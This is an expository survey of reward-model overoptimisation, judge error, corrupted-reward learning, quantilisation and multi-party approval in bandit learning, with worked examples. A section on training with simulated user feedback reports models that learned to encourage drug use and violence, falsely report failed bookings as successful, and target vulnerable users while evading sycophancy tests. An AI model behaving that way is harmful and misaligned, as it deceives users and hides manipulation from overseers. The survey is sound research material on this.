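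A Kullback–Leibler penalty limits how far a model moves from its starting point, but it doesn't determine whether the model moves toward better answers or toward the judge's errors. Suppose the judge misjudges 1% of the starting model's answers. A model that gives only those answers, in their original proportions, has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, from the starting model. A model that gives only the best 1% of answers, again in their original proportions, has the same divergence.

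### Does optimism make this worse?

An optimistic learner seeks out options it knows little about. If the reward model overrates one of them for lack of data, the labels collected when the learner tries it correct the score, but if the judges overrate it too, their labels confirm the score and the learner keeps choosing it. Optimism should therefore reduce the harm from model errors and may increase the harm from judge errors. Some premises of this argument are less secure than others.

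The safest claim is that fresh labels correct the model. An optimistic learner requests labels for the options with the highest plausible value, where an overestimate would do the most damage. But it needs those labels. A developer who added an uncertainty bonus while training on a fixed set of old comparisons would push the model towards untested answers and never find out what people think of them.

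It is less certain that an optimistic learner tries more misjudged options than other learners do. UCB tries them all, because it tries every option at least once, whereas a greedy learner may get stuck early on a correctly judged option and so avoid the misjudged ones by accident. A language model cannot try every answer, but an exploration bonus helps it find rare ones. Li and colleagues showed this with mathematics problems that the model could seldom solve. A rare misjudged answer should be as easy to find as a rare correct one. Still, ordinary sampling may find the same answers a little later, in which case the bonus only speeds up the search.

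The argument also assumes that the judges' error lasts. A user who approves of a confirmed booking may discover the next day that the booking doesn't exist. The option's average then falls and UCB switches to another option, but only if the learner receives feedback from after the discovery as well as the user's first reaction.

The weakest premise is that misjudged answers are common among unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues argue that learned evaluators break down on outputs unlike their training data, but those are mostly errors by models, not people. People might examine a strange answer more carefully than a familiar one. If the starting model already flatters its users, a greedy learner will find flattery at once, and a bonus for rare answers could pull the model away from it. So optimism can worsen judge error, depending on whether the misjudged answers are familiar or unfamiliar.

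### When the feedback cannot reveal the error

Everitt and colleagues formalize the problem as a corrupted-reward decision process. A learner moves between states by taking actions, and each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. The learner receives only an observed reward, which a corruption function computes from the state and its true reward. In most states the two rewards are equal. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, so the observed reward there is always 1.

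Without some restriction on the corruption function, no learner can be guaranteed to do well. For any world, one can construct a mirror world in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The learner can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 in every round. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the worst-case regret of any learner is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The robot, for example, can't tell whether the reward it observes for showering is corrupt, or whether showering really is that good and the reward for baking cakes is corrupt.

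Three assumptions make the task much easier: at most q states are corrupt, good states are plentiful, and the learner can reach any state and stay there. A learner that maximises observed reward can still do almost as badly as possible, with an average regret per round of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt (0.99 if n is 100). More surprisingly, a Bayesian learner that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do just as badly. Once it has seen every state, it settles on the one that looks best given the evidence, and in the worst case that state is corrupt.

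The learner can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other observation to check an inflated reward against. Regret becomes sublinear if the learner can also observe a state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states, so that most of the observations must be right. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is worthwhile. This solves errors that depend on where the learner is when it asks, but it doesn't help if the person in the kitchen is also mistaken about showers.

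### Choosing at random among the good options

Where no such cross-check exists, Everitt and colleagues use quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor. The learner picks at random, with equal probability, among all options that score above a threshold, instead of taking the one with the highest score.

Suppose 100 options score at least 0.8 and at most 10 of them are corrupt. The learner picks an honest option with probability at least 90/100. An honest option's true reward equals its score, so it is at least 0.8, and a corrupt option's true reward is at least 0. The expected true reward is therefore at least

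0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

In general, the guarantee is δ × (1 − q/m), where δ is the threshold, m is the number of options above it, and q is the maximum number of corrupt options. It holds even if an adversary chose which options to corrupt, as long as the adversary can't predict the random draw.

Raising the threshold improves the honest options in the draw but leaves fewer of them, so corrupt options can make up a larger share. If only 12 options score at least 0.8, and 10 may be corrupt, the guarantee is 0.13. If 100 options score at least 0.5, lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the guarantee to 0.45.

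In the example of the 500 answers, about 5 are misjudged and about 99 correctly judged ones have a value above 0.8. A random draw from these 104 has an expected true value of about 0.86, compared with 0.01 for the top-rated answer. The random draw also does slightly better than searching only 10 answers and taking the top-rated one. If trying an answer is harmless, the loss comes from always taking the top-rated answer, not from searching widely.

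Quantilisation gives up the best option in return. Even if nothing is corrupt, a learner that draws from options with rewards spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 loses about 0.1 per round compared with the best, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. The loss per round never shrinks, so regret is linear by design. The designer must also know roughly how many options may be corrupt, and the good ones must outnumber them. That count can mislead, because many different strategies may collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues warn that drawing among strategies then offers no protection. A flattering answer that a chatbot can word in a thousand ways would cause the same problem.

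They tested the idea in a small grid world with up to four goal tiles worth 0.9 each and one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. An ordinary learner that took a random action 10% of the time stayed on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, its average observed reward was 0.92 and its average true reward was 0.009. A quantilising learner with a threshold of 0.8 had nearly the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. With one goal tile, the quantilising learner's true reward fell to 0.05, because good options no longer outnumbered the corrupt one. Its results varied a lot between runs, since it picks one tile at random and stays there.

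### Pessimism and what it cannot learn

The other response is to avoid options that the data don't support. A pessimistic learner does this by subtracting the margin that UCB adds. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the system has given 850 short answers with an average approval of 0.70, and has tried a new style four times with four approvals. The short style's lower bound is 0.57 and the new style's is below zero, so the system keeps giving short answers. The new style would need about 75 approvals in a row to overtake the short style, but the pessimistic learner never tries it again.

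This caution makes sense for a learner that has to work from a fixed set of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that a policy that maximises the fitted reward can fail, whereas a pessimistic version succeeds if the data cover good answers well enough. With hundreds of options, some that the learner has hardly tested will have high averages by luck, and a maximiser picks those.

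Pessimism protects much less against judge error, because the margin it subtracts accounts for missing data but not biased data. If annotators have judged as many short answers as long ones but overrated the long ones, the learner subtracts the same margin from both and still prefers the long ones. Pessimism protects only against misjudged options that the learner has rarely or never tried.

The choice between these rules therefore depends on what the designer can trust. Optimism is justified when judges are right about nearly everything the learner might try, new labels are available and a bad trial does little harm. Pessimism suits a fixed dataset, or a setting where one bad choice could do serious harm. Quantilisation suits a designer who expects some judge errors, believes good options far outnumber them, and can accept a result that is good but not the best. A developer can also combine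 the rules, for instance by using optimism to choose which answers to show careful annotators and pessimism to choose which to give users. If the judges err often and there is no better source of evidence, the mirror-world argument applies and none of these rules will help.

### Measuring overoptimisation

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling (drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score), and checked the results with the gold model.

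The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed the curve

gold score = d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000, so it was a real prediction.

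The gold model both provided the labels and defined the true value, so these experiments contain no judge error. They show how much damage model error can do alone. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. The Kullback–Leibler penalty was less useful. It acted much like early stopping, making the gold score level off earlier without improving it at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

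Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how the amount of data limits the gain. In their theory, the best achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence the developer allows. Beyond a K of about log M, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model. With between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, although for the smallest reward model log M itself fitted almost as well.

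This growth is very slow. If every comparison were relevant to the question at hand, the upper limit on the gain would be 3.8 standard deviations of the true values for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data would raise the limit by little more than a third. The trend also persisted when random noise made a third of the labels wrong.

In both the theory and the experiments, the developers choose which pairs to compare before seeing any labels. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, which an optimistic learner uses, to future work. In the simplest version of their model, it could increase the gain only moderately. Their construction uses about M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, whereas a knockout tournament with honest labels finds the best of M + 1 answers with M comparisons. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of the number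 of answers, the tournament would increase it by a factor of at most about 1.4.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues examined judge error directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users, whose thumbs-up or thumbs-down came from another language model. They trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until approval stopped rising. Because each round used new feedback, the model could not exploit an error for long if new labels would correct it.

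They built four settings in which they expected users to approve of responses that didn't benefit them. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as using drugs, and approved if it supported that desire. In another, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the error. The other two covered political questions and advice on whether to do something harmful for the first time.

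Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. The model encouraged drug use and violence, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions and agreed with extreme political views. Larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Williams and colleagues also tested a therapy setting in which only some users were vulnerable, because most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

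The theory of contextual bandits makes this less surprising. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and that 90% of them approve of encouragement and 30% approve of honest advice. Among the other users, 10% approve of encouragement and 80% approve of honest advice. Giving everyone honest advice would yield 79% approval overall. Encouraging everyone would cut that to about 12%, but encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise it to 80.2%. The overall gain is tiny, but the 60-point difference in approval within the vulnerable group is easy to detect. With a million users, a separate UCB learner for the 20,000 vulnerable ones would give them honest advice at most about 224 times on average.

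Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to notice. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved scores on such tests. Letting a second model veto harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated, in situations chosen to provoke the problem. It shows that such training can find and exploit a judge's errors, but not how often real users make such errors. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues with real annotators, in which RLHF led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. Those results make the mechanism more credible, though the cases were less extreme.

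### Which of these systems explored deliberately

None of the experiments on reward hacking described here used an optimistic exploration bonus. Gao and colleagues describe none, and Aouad and colleagues worked from comparisons collected in advance. The learners in the grid world explored by acting at random, and the model in the user-approval study found new behaviour only through random sampling. That model still found manipulation, so reward hacking does not require optimism. Williams and colleagues expect better exploration to make manipulation more effective, but they didn't test this.

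The experiments on XPO, SE-POPO and GEB compared models with and without a bonus, but they were not designed to detect reward hacking. Models trained with XPO and SE-POPO gave somewhat longer answers. This could be a sign of reward hacking, since judges often overrate length, or a side effect of how those bonuses work.

The 2026 surveys also leave the question open. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that reward hacking is a structural result of optimising hard against a simplified measure of what people want, and that it becomes more serious as models become more capable. They present this hypothesis as unifying many observations. Liu and colleagues treat reward hacking as decision-making with a wrong model, and regard safe optimisation of an imperfect score as an open problem.

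The claim that optimism worsens judge error therefore rests on the argument above, not on a measurement. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the bonus and one without, using the same number of labels from the same judge. The judge would need a known flaw, such as approving any answer that cites a source, even an invented one, and the researchers would need an independent way to check the answers. Repeating the test with starting models that cite invented sources at different rates would show whether the bonus does more harm when misjudged answers are rare.

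## What joint approval is and how to find it

Before a company releases an AI system, its safety team, its lawyers and outside experts may each have to sign off. Joint approval means that every party must approve, so one refusal is enough to block a proposal.

### Four scores and a requirement

Suppose three parties judge a system's answers, and a developer can choose between two options. Two of the parties approve of all of option 1's answers, and the third approves of 40% of them. Each party approves of 75% of option 2's answers.

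| Measure | Option 1: (1.0, 1.0, 0.4) | Option 2: (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Nash welfare | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Share of answers that all three approve | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

The average ranks option 1 first because two fully satisfied parties make up for the third. The minimum ranks option 2 first because it counts only the least satisfied party. The product also ranks option 2 first, as does Nash welfare, which for three parties is the cube root of the product. These two measures always rank options in the same order, but they can give different regret.

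The product and Nash welfare are zero if any party's approval rate is zero, but otherwise they let one party's gain offset another's loss. For example, approval rates of (1.0, 1.0, 0.1) have a product of 0.10, and rates of (0.45, 0.45, 0.45) have a product of 0.09. Both measures therefore rank the first option higher, even though one party rejects 90% of the answers.

Joint approval doesn't allow this kind of trade. Each party has its own threshold, and an option passes only if it reaches all of them, so the developer never has to compare one party's satisfaction with another's. If every party requires 70%, option 2 passes and option 1 fails. If the first two parties require 80% and the third only 40%, option 1 passes and option 2 fails.

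### Approving a policy or approving each answer

These thresholds apply to a policy as a whole. A party accepts the policy if it approves of enough of the answers on average. A stricter rule requires every party to approve of each answer before anyone receives it.

The parties' separate approval rates don't determine how many answers they all approve of. Suppose two parties each approve of half of the answers. They jointly approve of 50% if it is the same half, 25% if their judgments are independent, and none if they approve of opposite halves.

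The joint rate is at most the lowest individual rate. For N parties, it is at least the sum of their rates minus (N − 1), or zero if that is negative. For option 2, this gives a range of 25% to 75%. If no two of the three parties ever reject the same answer, all three approve only 25% of its answers, which is worse than the 40% for option 1. A developer who records only each party's approval rate can't tell which option has the higher joint rate. That requires recording all the parties' votes on the same answers.

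*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dataset called CoVal, in which annotators ranked four AI answers to each of 319 ethical prompts. For 175 of the prompts, or 55%, at least one answer had every annotator's approval. Flagging an answer as unacceptable was optional, so some of this approval may only mean that nobody objected.

When there is an answer that everyone accepts, choosing the answer with the highest average approval will also find it, because only an answer that everyone accepts has an average approval of 100%. But there may be more than one acceptable answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three Malaysian participants judge three answers to each of 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics. For 85 prompts, at least two answers each had the approval of two or more participants. Training a model towards only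 the top answer discards other answers that most participants accepted.

### A mixture that passes when no single option does

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies how to find a policy that every party accepts. There are n parties and m options, and a policy is a lottery that picks option j with probability x_j. For example, a company might send 90% of requests to a capable but risky model and 10% to a safer one.

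Party i gives option j a value u_i(j) between 0 and 1. It accepts a lottery if its expected utility reaches its threshold τ_i:

x_1 u_i(1) + … + x_m u_i(m) ≥ τ_i.

The threshold might be the value of the system already in use. The designer doesn't know the values or the thresholds, and can only propose a lottery to a party and get a yes or no.

One of the paper's examples has three parties and three options.

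| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of option 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Value of option 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Value of option 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Threshold | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Party 2 rejects option 1, party 3 rejects option 2, and party 1 rejects option 3. But a lottery that picks options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 gives parties 1, 2 and 3 expected utilities of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, so all three accept it.

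Because the probabilities add up to 1, the three thresholds simplify to:

- party 3 accepts if x_3 is at least 0.125;
- party 1 accepts if x_1 is at least x_3;
- party 2 accepts if 0.8x_1 + 0.5x_3 is at most 0.3.

Party 3 insists on some of option 3, party 1 wants at least as much of option 1 to make up for it, and party 2 limits how much there can be of both.

All three parties accept this lottery, although every option it draws is one that some party would reject on its own. This is reasonable if the parties care about averages over many requests, such as average speed or accuracy, but not if a party considers one of the options intolerable even once. The model can represent such a refusal only when the party values all its acceptable options at exactly its threshold. Nothing can then offset a worse option, so the party rejects every lottery that includes one.

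Sometimes no lottery passes. In the paper's two-party example, party 1 values option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0, party 2 does the opposite, and both thresholds are 0.6. Each party's favourite would need a probability of at least 0.6, but the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

### Learning a party's boundary from yes and no

The possible lotteries form a simplex. With three options, this is a triangle whose corners are the single options and whose edges are mixtures of two. Each party accepts the lotteries on one side of a straight line through the triangle, so the algorithm needs two points to find that line.

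To find party 3's line, the algorithm first asks party 3 about each corner. Party 3 rejects options 1 and 2 and accepts option 3. Party 3's expected utility rises steadily along the edge from option 1 to option 3, so its answer changes from no to yes exactly once. The algorithm finds the point where it changes by binary search. Party 3 accepts mixtures with 50%, 25% and 12.5% of option 3 and rejects one with 6.25%, so the search continues between 6.25% and 12.5%.

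The search can stop because values and thresholds are multiples of a fixed precision ε, here 0.1. The turning point must then be a fraction with a denominator of at most 10, and any two such fractions are at least 0.01 apart. After eight questions, the remaining interval contains only one such fraction, 1/8. A second search along the edge from option 2 to option 3 finds the other turning point. The two searches and the three corners take 19 questions in total. With m options, the algorithm needs m − 1 turning points, so learning one party's boundary takes on the order of m log(1/ε) questions.

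Learning all three boundaries would take 57 questions. The deterministic algorithm of Choo and colleagues saves some of these by learning a party's boundary only when that party rejects the current proposal. Each proposal satisfies all the boundaries learned so far and, among those lotteries, puts as much probability as possible on option 1, then on option 2, and so on. In the example, it works as follows:

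1. The algorithm proposes option 1 alone. Party 1 accepts and party 2 rejects, so the algorithm learns party 2's boundary.
2. It proposes (0.375, 0.625, 0). Party 1 accepts and party 3 rejects, so the algorithm learns party 3's boundary.
3. It proposes (0.297, 0.578, 0.125). Party 1 accepts, and the other two must accept because the proposal satisfies their boundaries.

This takes 43 questions, and the algorithm never finds party 1's boundary. It searches for any acceptable lottery rather than the best one. The final lottery leaves parties 2 and 3 exactly at their thresholds, whereas (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) gives every party a little more than it requires.

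### How many questions it takes

Leaving out constants, the bounds on the number of questions are:

| Method | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Learning every party's boundary | nm log(1/ε) |
| Deterministic algorithm, worst case | n² + nm log(1/ε) |
| Randomised algorithm, on average | nm log n + min(n, m³ log n) × m log(1/ε) |
| Lower bound for any algorithm, with k = min(n, m) | (n − k) + (k − 1) log(1/ε) |

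The n² term covers the case where each new proposal satisfies nearly everyone and the last party asked rejects it. The deterministic algorithm's worst-case bound is therefore never lower than the number of questions needed to learn every boundary. The algorithm saves questions when only a few parties are hard to satisfy. A designer who can guess which parties these are should ask them first.

The randomised algorithm learns the boundaries of a random sample of parties, proposes a lottery that satisfies them, and then asks every party whether it approves. It doubles the weight of each party that rejects, so that party is more likely to be in the next sample. This works because a group of at most m parties determines the outcome. At least one party in this group rejects any failed proposal, so the group's weights grow until the sample is likely to contain all of its members.

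For three options, the constants in the proof imply that the algorithm learns the boundaries of at most about 4,050 out of 10,000 parties on average, or 6,050 out of a million. The total number of questions may still be large, because the algorithm asks everyone again in each round. Once there are more than 1/ε parties, the nm log n term alone exceeds nm log(1/ε). With many parties, the main benefit is therefore that few of them have to answer a long series of questions.

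The logarithm in the lower bound comes from cases where only one lottery wins every party's approval. Suppose three parties each value a different option and nothing else, and their thresholds are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Only the lottery with exactly those probabilities satisfies all three. At a precision of 0.01, there are 4,851 sets of three positive thresholds that add up to 1. Each answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so some cases need at least 13 questions.

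Choo and colleagues also prove that the algorithm can need on the order of m questions even with a single party. For instance, the party may accept only one option, and only when it is offered with certainty rather than in a mixture. The algorithm then has to try the options one by one.

### Why everyone must be asked, and what a proof of impossibility is for

The linear dependence on n is unavoidable whenever a lottery passes. If an algorithm declared a lottery acceptable without asking one of the parties, it could be wrong, because that party might reject every lottery without changing the others' answers. To be right in every case, the algorithm has to ask each party at least once.

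Proving that nothing can pass may require far fewer parties. If one party rejects each option individually, it also rejects every mixture, so that party alone is enough for the proof. Otherwise, if nothing can pass, Helly's theorem from geometry guarantees that some group of at most m parties has conflicting demands. With three options and a thousand parties, three or fewer parties are enough to show that nothing can pass. The algorithms can name such a group without asking any more questions.

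The designer then knows to change the options instead of continuing to search. In the two-party example, a new option worth 0.6 to both parties would pass on its own. An option worth 0.5 to both would not help in any mixture, because the parties' utilities would still add up to 1, below the 1.2 that their thresholds add up to. A learner that only sees its proposals fail can't tell whether it needs more time or better options.

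### Exact answers from honest parties

These guarantees assume that parties answer truthfully. Choo and colleagues deliberately set aside the possibility that a party rejects an acceptable lottery in the hope of getting a better one.

They also assume that the answers contain no mistakes and leave noisy answers to future work. Binary search is fragile to mistakes because it never returns to the half it has ruled out. Suppose party 3 mistakenly rejects the mixture with 25% of option 3 in both searches and answers everything else correctly. The algorithm then places its boundary at 25% instead of 12.5%. Party 1 would now require at least 25% of option 1, which makes 0.8x_1 + 0.5x_3 at least 0.325, above party 2's limit of 0.3. The two wrong answers therefore produce a false proof that no lottery is acceptable to all parties. A mistaken acceptance can instead let through a lottery that a party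 would reject on reflection.

Finite precision is necessary too. If thresholds could be any real numbers, the only acceptable lottery could be anywhere on an edge, and no finite series of yes/no answers could always identify it. When values and thresholds are rounded by at most ε, a lottery that beats every true threshold by at least 2ε still passes, and a lottery that passes can fall short of a true threshold by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the shortfall can be up to 0.2, which is large for a safety requirement.

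### Rules weaker than unanimity

Unanimity lets one party block every option, so a designer may want a weaker rule, such as choosing the lottery that the most parties accept. Choo and colleagues prove that finding this lottery is NP-hard even if the designer knows every value and threshold, so no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. The difficulty comes from mixing options, since the designer can count the votes for each option on a short list of single options.

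Dong and colleagues study which options a group should accept when each party both ranks the options and says which ones it approves. One simple rule accepts any option that at least a fixed share of the parties approve, such as half or 90%. Joint approval sets that share at 100%. With a lower threshold, an option can pass however strongly the remaining parties object, and even if they all object for the same reason.

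Veto budgets give more protection to a minority that agrees on what it dislikes. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) traces the idea to a 1981 paper by Hervé Moulin. Each of n parties receives enough budget to block 1/n of the options, and parties can pool their budgets. In Dong and colleagues' version, the disapproval veto core, a group of s parties blocks an option if they all disapprove of it and all prefer more than a fraction 1 − s/n of the options to it.

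With ten parties and five options, for example, three parties can block the option they all like least, because each of them prefers 80% of the options to it and the rule requires more than 70% for a group of three. Two parties can't, because they would need more than 80%. Five parties can block their two least favourite options if they agree on both.

Moulin proved that at least one option always survives under his rule, which doesn't use approvals. The same holds for the disapproval veto core, because it blocks an option only if the group also disapproves of it. But an option can survive even if hardly anyone approves of it. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues multiply each party's budget by a factor ω, which guarantees every surviving option the approval of at least a share 1 − 1/ω of the parties. That is half for ω = 2 and 90% for ω = 10. If ω exceeds the number of parties, a single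 disapproval blocks an option, and the rule becomes joint approval.

Doubling everyone's budget also doubles the power of very small groups. A third rule, the approval-weighted veto core, avoids most of this increase by dividing a group's size by the number of parties that approve of the option instead of by the total number. The table shows what share of options a group can be sure of blocking when there are 100 parties.

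| Size of group | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Doubled budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 25 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The approval-weighted rule therefore requires majority approval without giving ten parties much more power than their share. If no option has the approval of half the parties, the rule accepts nothing.

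These differences show up in the CoVal data, where the disapproval veto core accepted an answer with less than 50% approval on 52 of the 319 prompts. On 50 prompts, a simple majority rule accepted an answer that some group could have blocked with less than its ordinary budget. The approval-weighted rule made neither mistake. However, when an answer had unanimous approval, all three rules usually accepted others as well. Dong and colleagues fix this by comparing the surviving options in pairs, so that a unanimously approved option beats any that lacks unanimous approval. The combined rule accepts only unanimously approved options when there are any, and otherwise requires at least majority approval.

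Veto budgets can also work when there are too many options to list, such as all the statements a group might agree on. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) does this by asking people which option in a set they like least. But veto budgets depend on how each party ranks the options, so they always require more information than a yes or no. Dong and colleagues also assume that parties report their rankings and approvals truthfully, and leave open how far their rules would encourage honesty.

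## Regret when several parties must be satisfied

Requiring several parties' approval can leave UCB's regret almost unchanged or make sublinear regret impossible, depending on what the learner tries to maximise and how much of the parties' feedback it sees. In this section, regret means the loss in the stated objective, and the parties answer honestly.

### Seeing only whether everyone approved

Suppose all parties vote on each answer, and the learner receives a 1 if everyone approves and a 0 otherwise. The expected value of this bit is the option's joint approval rate. If that rate is the objective, the learner has an ordinary yes/no reward, so the theorem for UCB1 applies unchanged and gives regret of order √(KT log T), whatever the number of parties. Lotteries over options don't help, because a lottery's joint rate is an average of the options' joint rates.

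Full approval becomes rarer as the number of parties grows. If ten parties vote independently, and each approves of one option 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, all ten approve of the first option 60% of the time and the second 35% of the time. With 100 such parties, the rates fall to 0.6% and 0.003%. Over 10,000 rounds, always choosing the better option would win full approval only about 59 times. Regret therefore can't exceed about 59, so low regret doesn't mean that the parties are satisfied.

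The bit also doesn't show who refused. If an option has a joint approval rate of 40%, one party may reject 60% of its answers, or two parties may each reject a different 30%. A developer would fix these problems differently, and they matter differently to a learner that maximises the lowest individual approval rate, which is 40% in the first case and 70% in the second. Suppose the parties always agree on a second option and approve it 55% of the time. That option is better by 0.15 in the first case and worse by 0.15 in the second, but the learner sees the same distribution of bits in both. Any learner must therefore lose at least 0.075 per round in one of the cases.

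### Maximising the minimum

If the learner sees every party's vote, it can estimate each party's approval rate and maximise the lowest one. Suppose that no party's average is off by more than ε. The party with the lowest true rate then has an average of at most that rate plus ε, so the lowest average can't be higher than this. It also can't be more than ε below the true minimum, because every party's true rate is at least the minimum. Therefore,

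|lowest average − true minimum| ≤ the largest error for any one party.

A learner with N parties needs a margin that covers all of them at once. If the chance of error for each party is at most t^(−4)/N, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most t^(−4), even if their votes are correlated. Setting e^(−2na²) equal to t^(−4)/N and solving for a gives

index = lowest average approval + √((2 ln t + ½ ln N) / n).

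The rest of the proof is the same as for UCB1. The learner chooses a worse option at most

(8 ln T + 2 ln N) / gap² + 1 + π²/3

times on average, where the gap is the difference between the two minimums. For the options with approval rates of (1.0, 1.0, 0.4) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75), this gap is 0.35. Over 10,000 rounds, the main term is about 602 for one party, 619 for three and 714 for a thousand. Without reference to the gaps, the regret is of order √(KT log(NT)), so the √T rate survives.

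*Bandit Max-Min Fair Allocation* (2025) considers a different minimum. The learner divides m items among the parties in each round, and the minimum is the worst-off party's total over all rounds, so the parties can take turns doing well. The paper shows that replacing actual values with expected ones changes the regret by at most order m√(T ln T). The argument is similar, since each party's total differs from its expectation by at most that order, and the minimum changes by no more than the largest of these differences.

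A designer might instead promise each party a certain fraction of the most it could get, and maximise total reward subject to that promise. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) studies this problem. Over T rounds, its main algorithm has regret of order √T in total reward and T^(3/4) in the promised shares. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 and about 31,600 over a million rounds. The lower bound is √T for each, so it is unclear whether the higher regret in the promised shares can be avoided.

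### The product of the parties' utilities

Suppose 51 parties want only option 1 and 49 want only option 2. Always choosing option 1 maximizes the average utility but gives 49 parties nothing. The product of the parties' expected utilities is highest under a lottery that picks option 1 with probability 0.51 and option 2 with probability 0.49. *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret* (Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen, 2022) uses a similar example to explain why the learner should choose among lotteries.

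The product is also easy to estimate, because its error is at most the sum of the errors in the parties' utilities. If the utilities change one at a time, each change moves the product by no more than that utility changed, since the other factors are at most 1. Hossain, Micha and Shah used this bound in 2021 to prove regret of order √T for a UCB algorithm, but they added the exploration bonus to the product as a whole, which made the best lottery hard to compute.

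Jones and colleagues add a margin to each party's average utility, then choose the lottery that maximises the product of the resulting values. The logarithm of this product is a sum of concave functions, so standard methods can maximise it. The regret is of order √(NKT) + NK, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Their margin is narrower for parties whose average is close to 1. This works because the regret in a round is negligible if many parties' plausible utilities are clearly below 1. For example, if 100 parties can each get at most 0.9, the product is at most 0.00003, and so is the regret. In the remaining rounds most parties are nearly satisfied, and the narrow margins keep the total error small.

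The √T rate can be a weak guarantee when there are many parties, because multiplying many numbers below one gives a tiny product. Suppose one option gives ten parties 0.5 each and another gives them 0.6. The products are about 0.001 and 0.006, so always choosing the worse option for a million rounds gives a regret of about 5,070. The bound √(NKT) is about 4,470, even without constants and logarithms. A learner could therefore meet this bound while choosing the worse option most of the time.

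### Nash welfare near zero

Nash welfare avoids this problem of scale. The same two options have Nash welfare of 0.5 and 0.6, and always choosing the worse one gives a regret of 100,000. But Nash welfare is much harder to learn.

The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues first tries each option a few hundred times if there are two options and a million rounds. It then keeps an upper confidence bound on every party's utility from every option,

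average + 4√(average × L / n) + 8L/n, where L = ln(NKT²).

In each round, the algorithm finds the lottery with the highest Nash welfare according to its confidence bounds on the parties' average utilities, draws an option from it and observes every party's utility from that option. The margin between a bound and the observed average is narrower when the average is close to zero, where errors do the most damage. This is justified because a quantity between 0 and 1 with a tiny mean also has a tiny variance. With three parties, two options and a million rounds, the margin after 100,000 tries of an option is about 0.05 for an average of 0.5 and 0.002 for an average of zero.

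The regret is of order K^(2/N) × T^((N−1)/N) + K, ignoring logarithms. An ordinary Hoeffding margin would raise the exponent of T to (2N−1)/(2N). The table shows only the powers of T for a million rounds.

| Parties | Zhang and colleagues' margin | Average per round | Hoeffding margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 31,600 |
| 5 | 63,000 | 0.063 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 251,000 | 0.25 | 501,000 |

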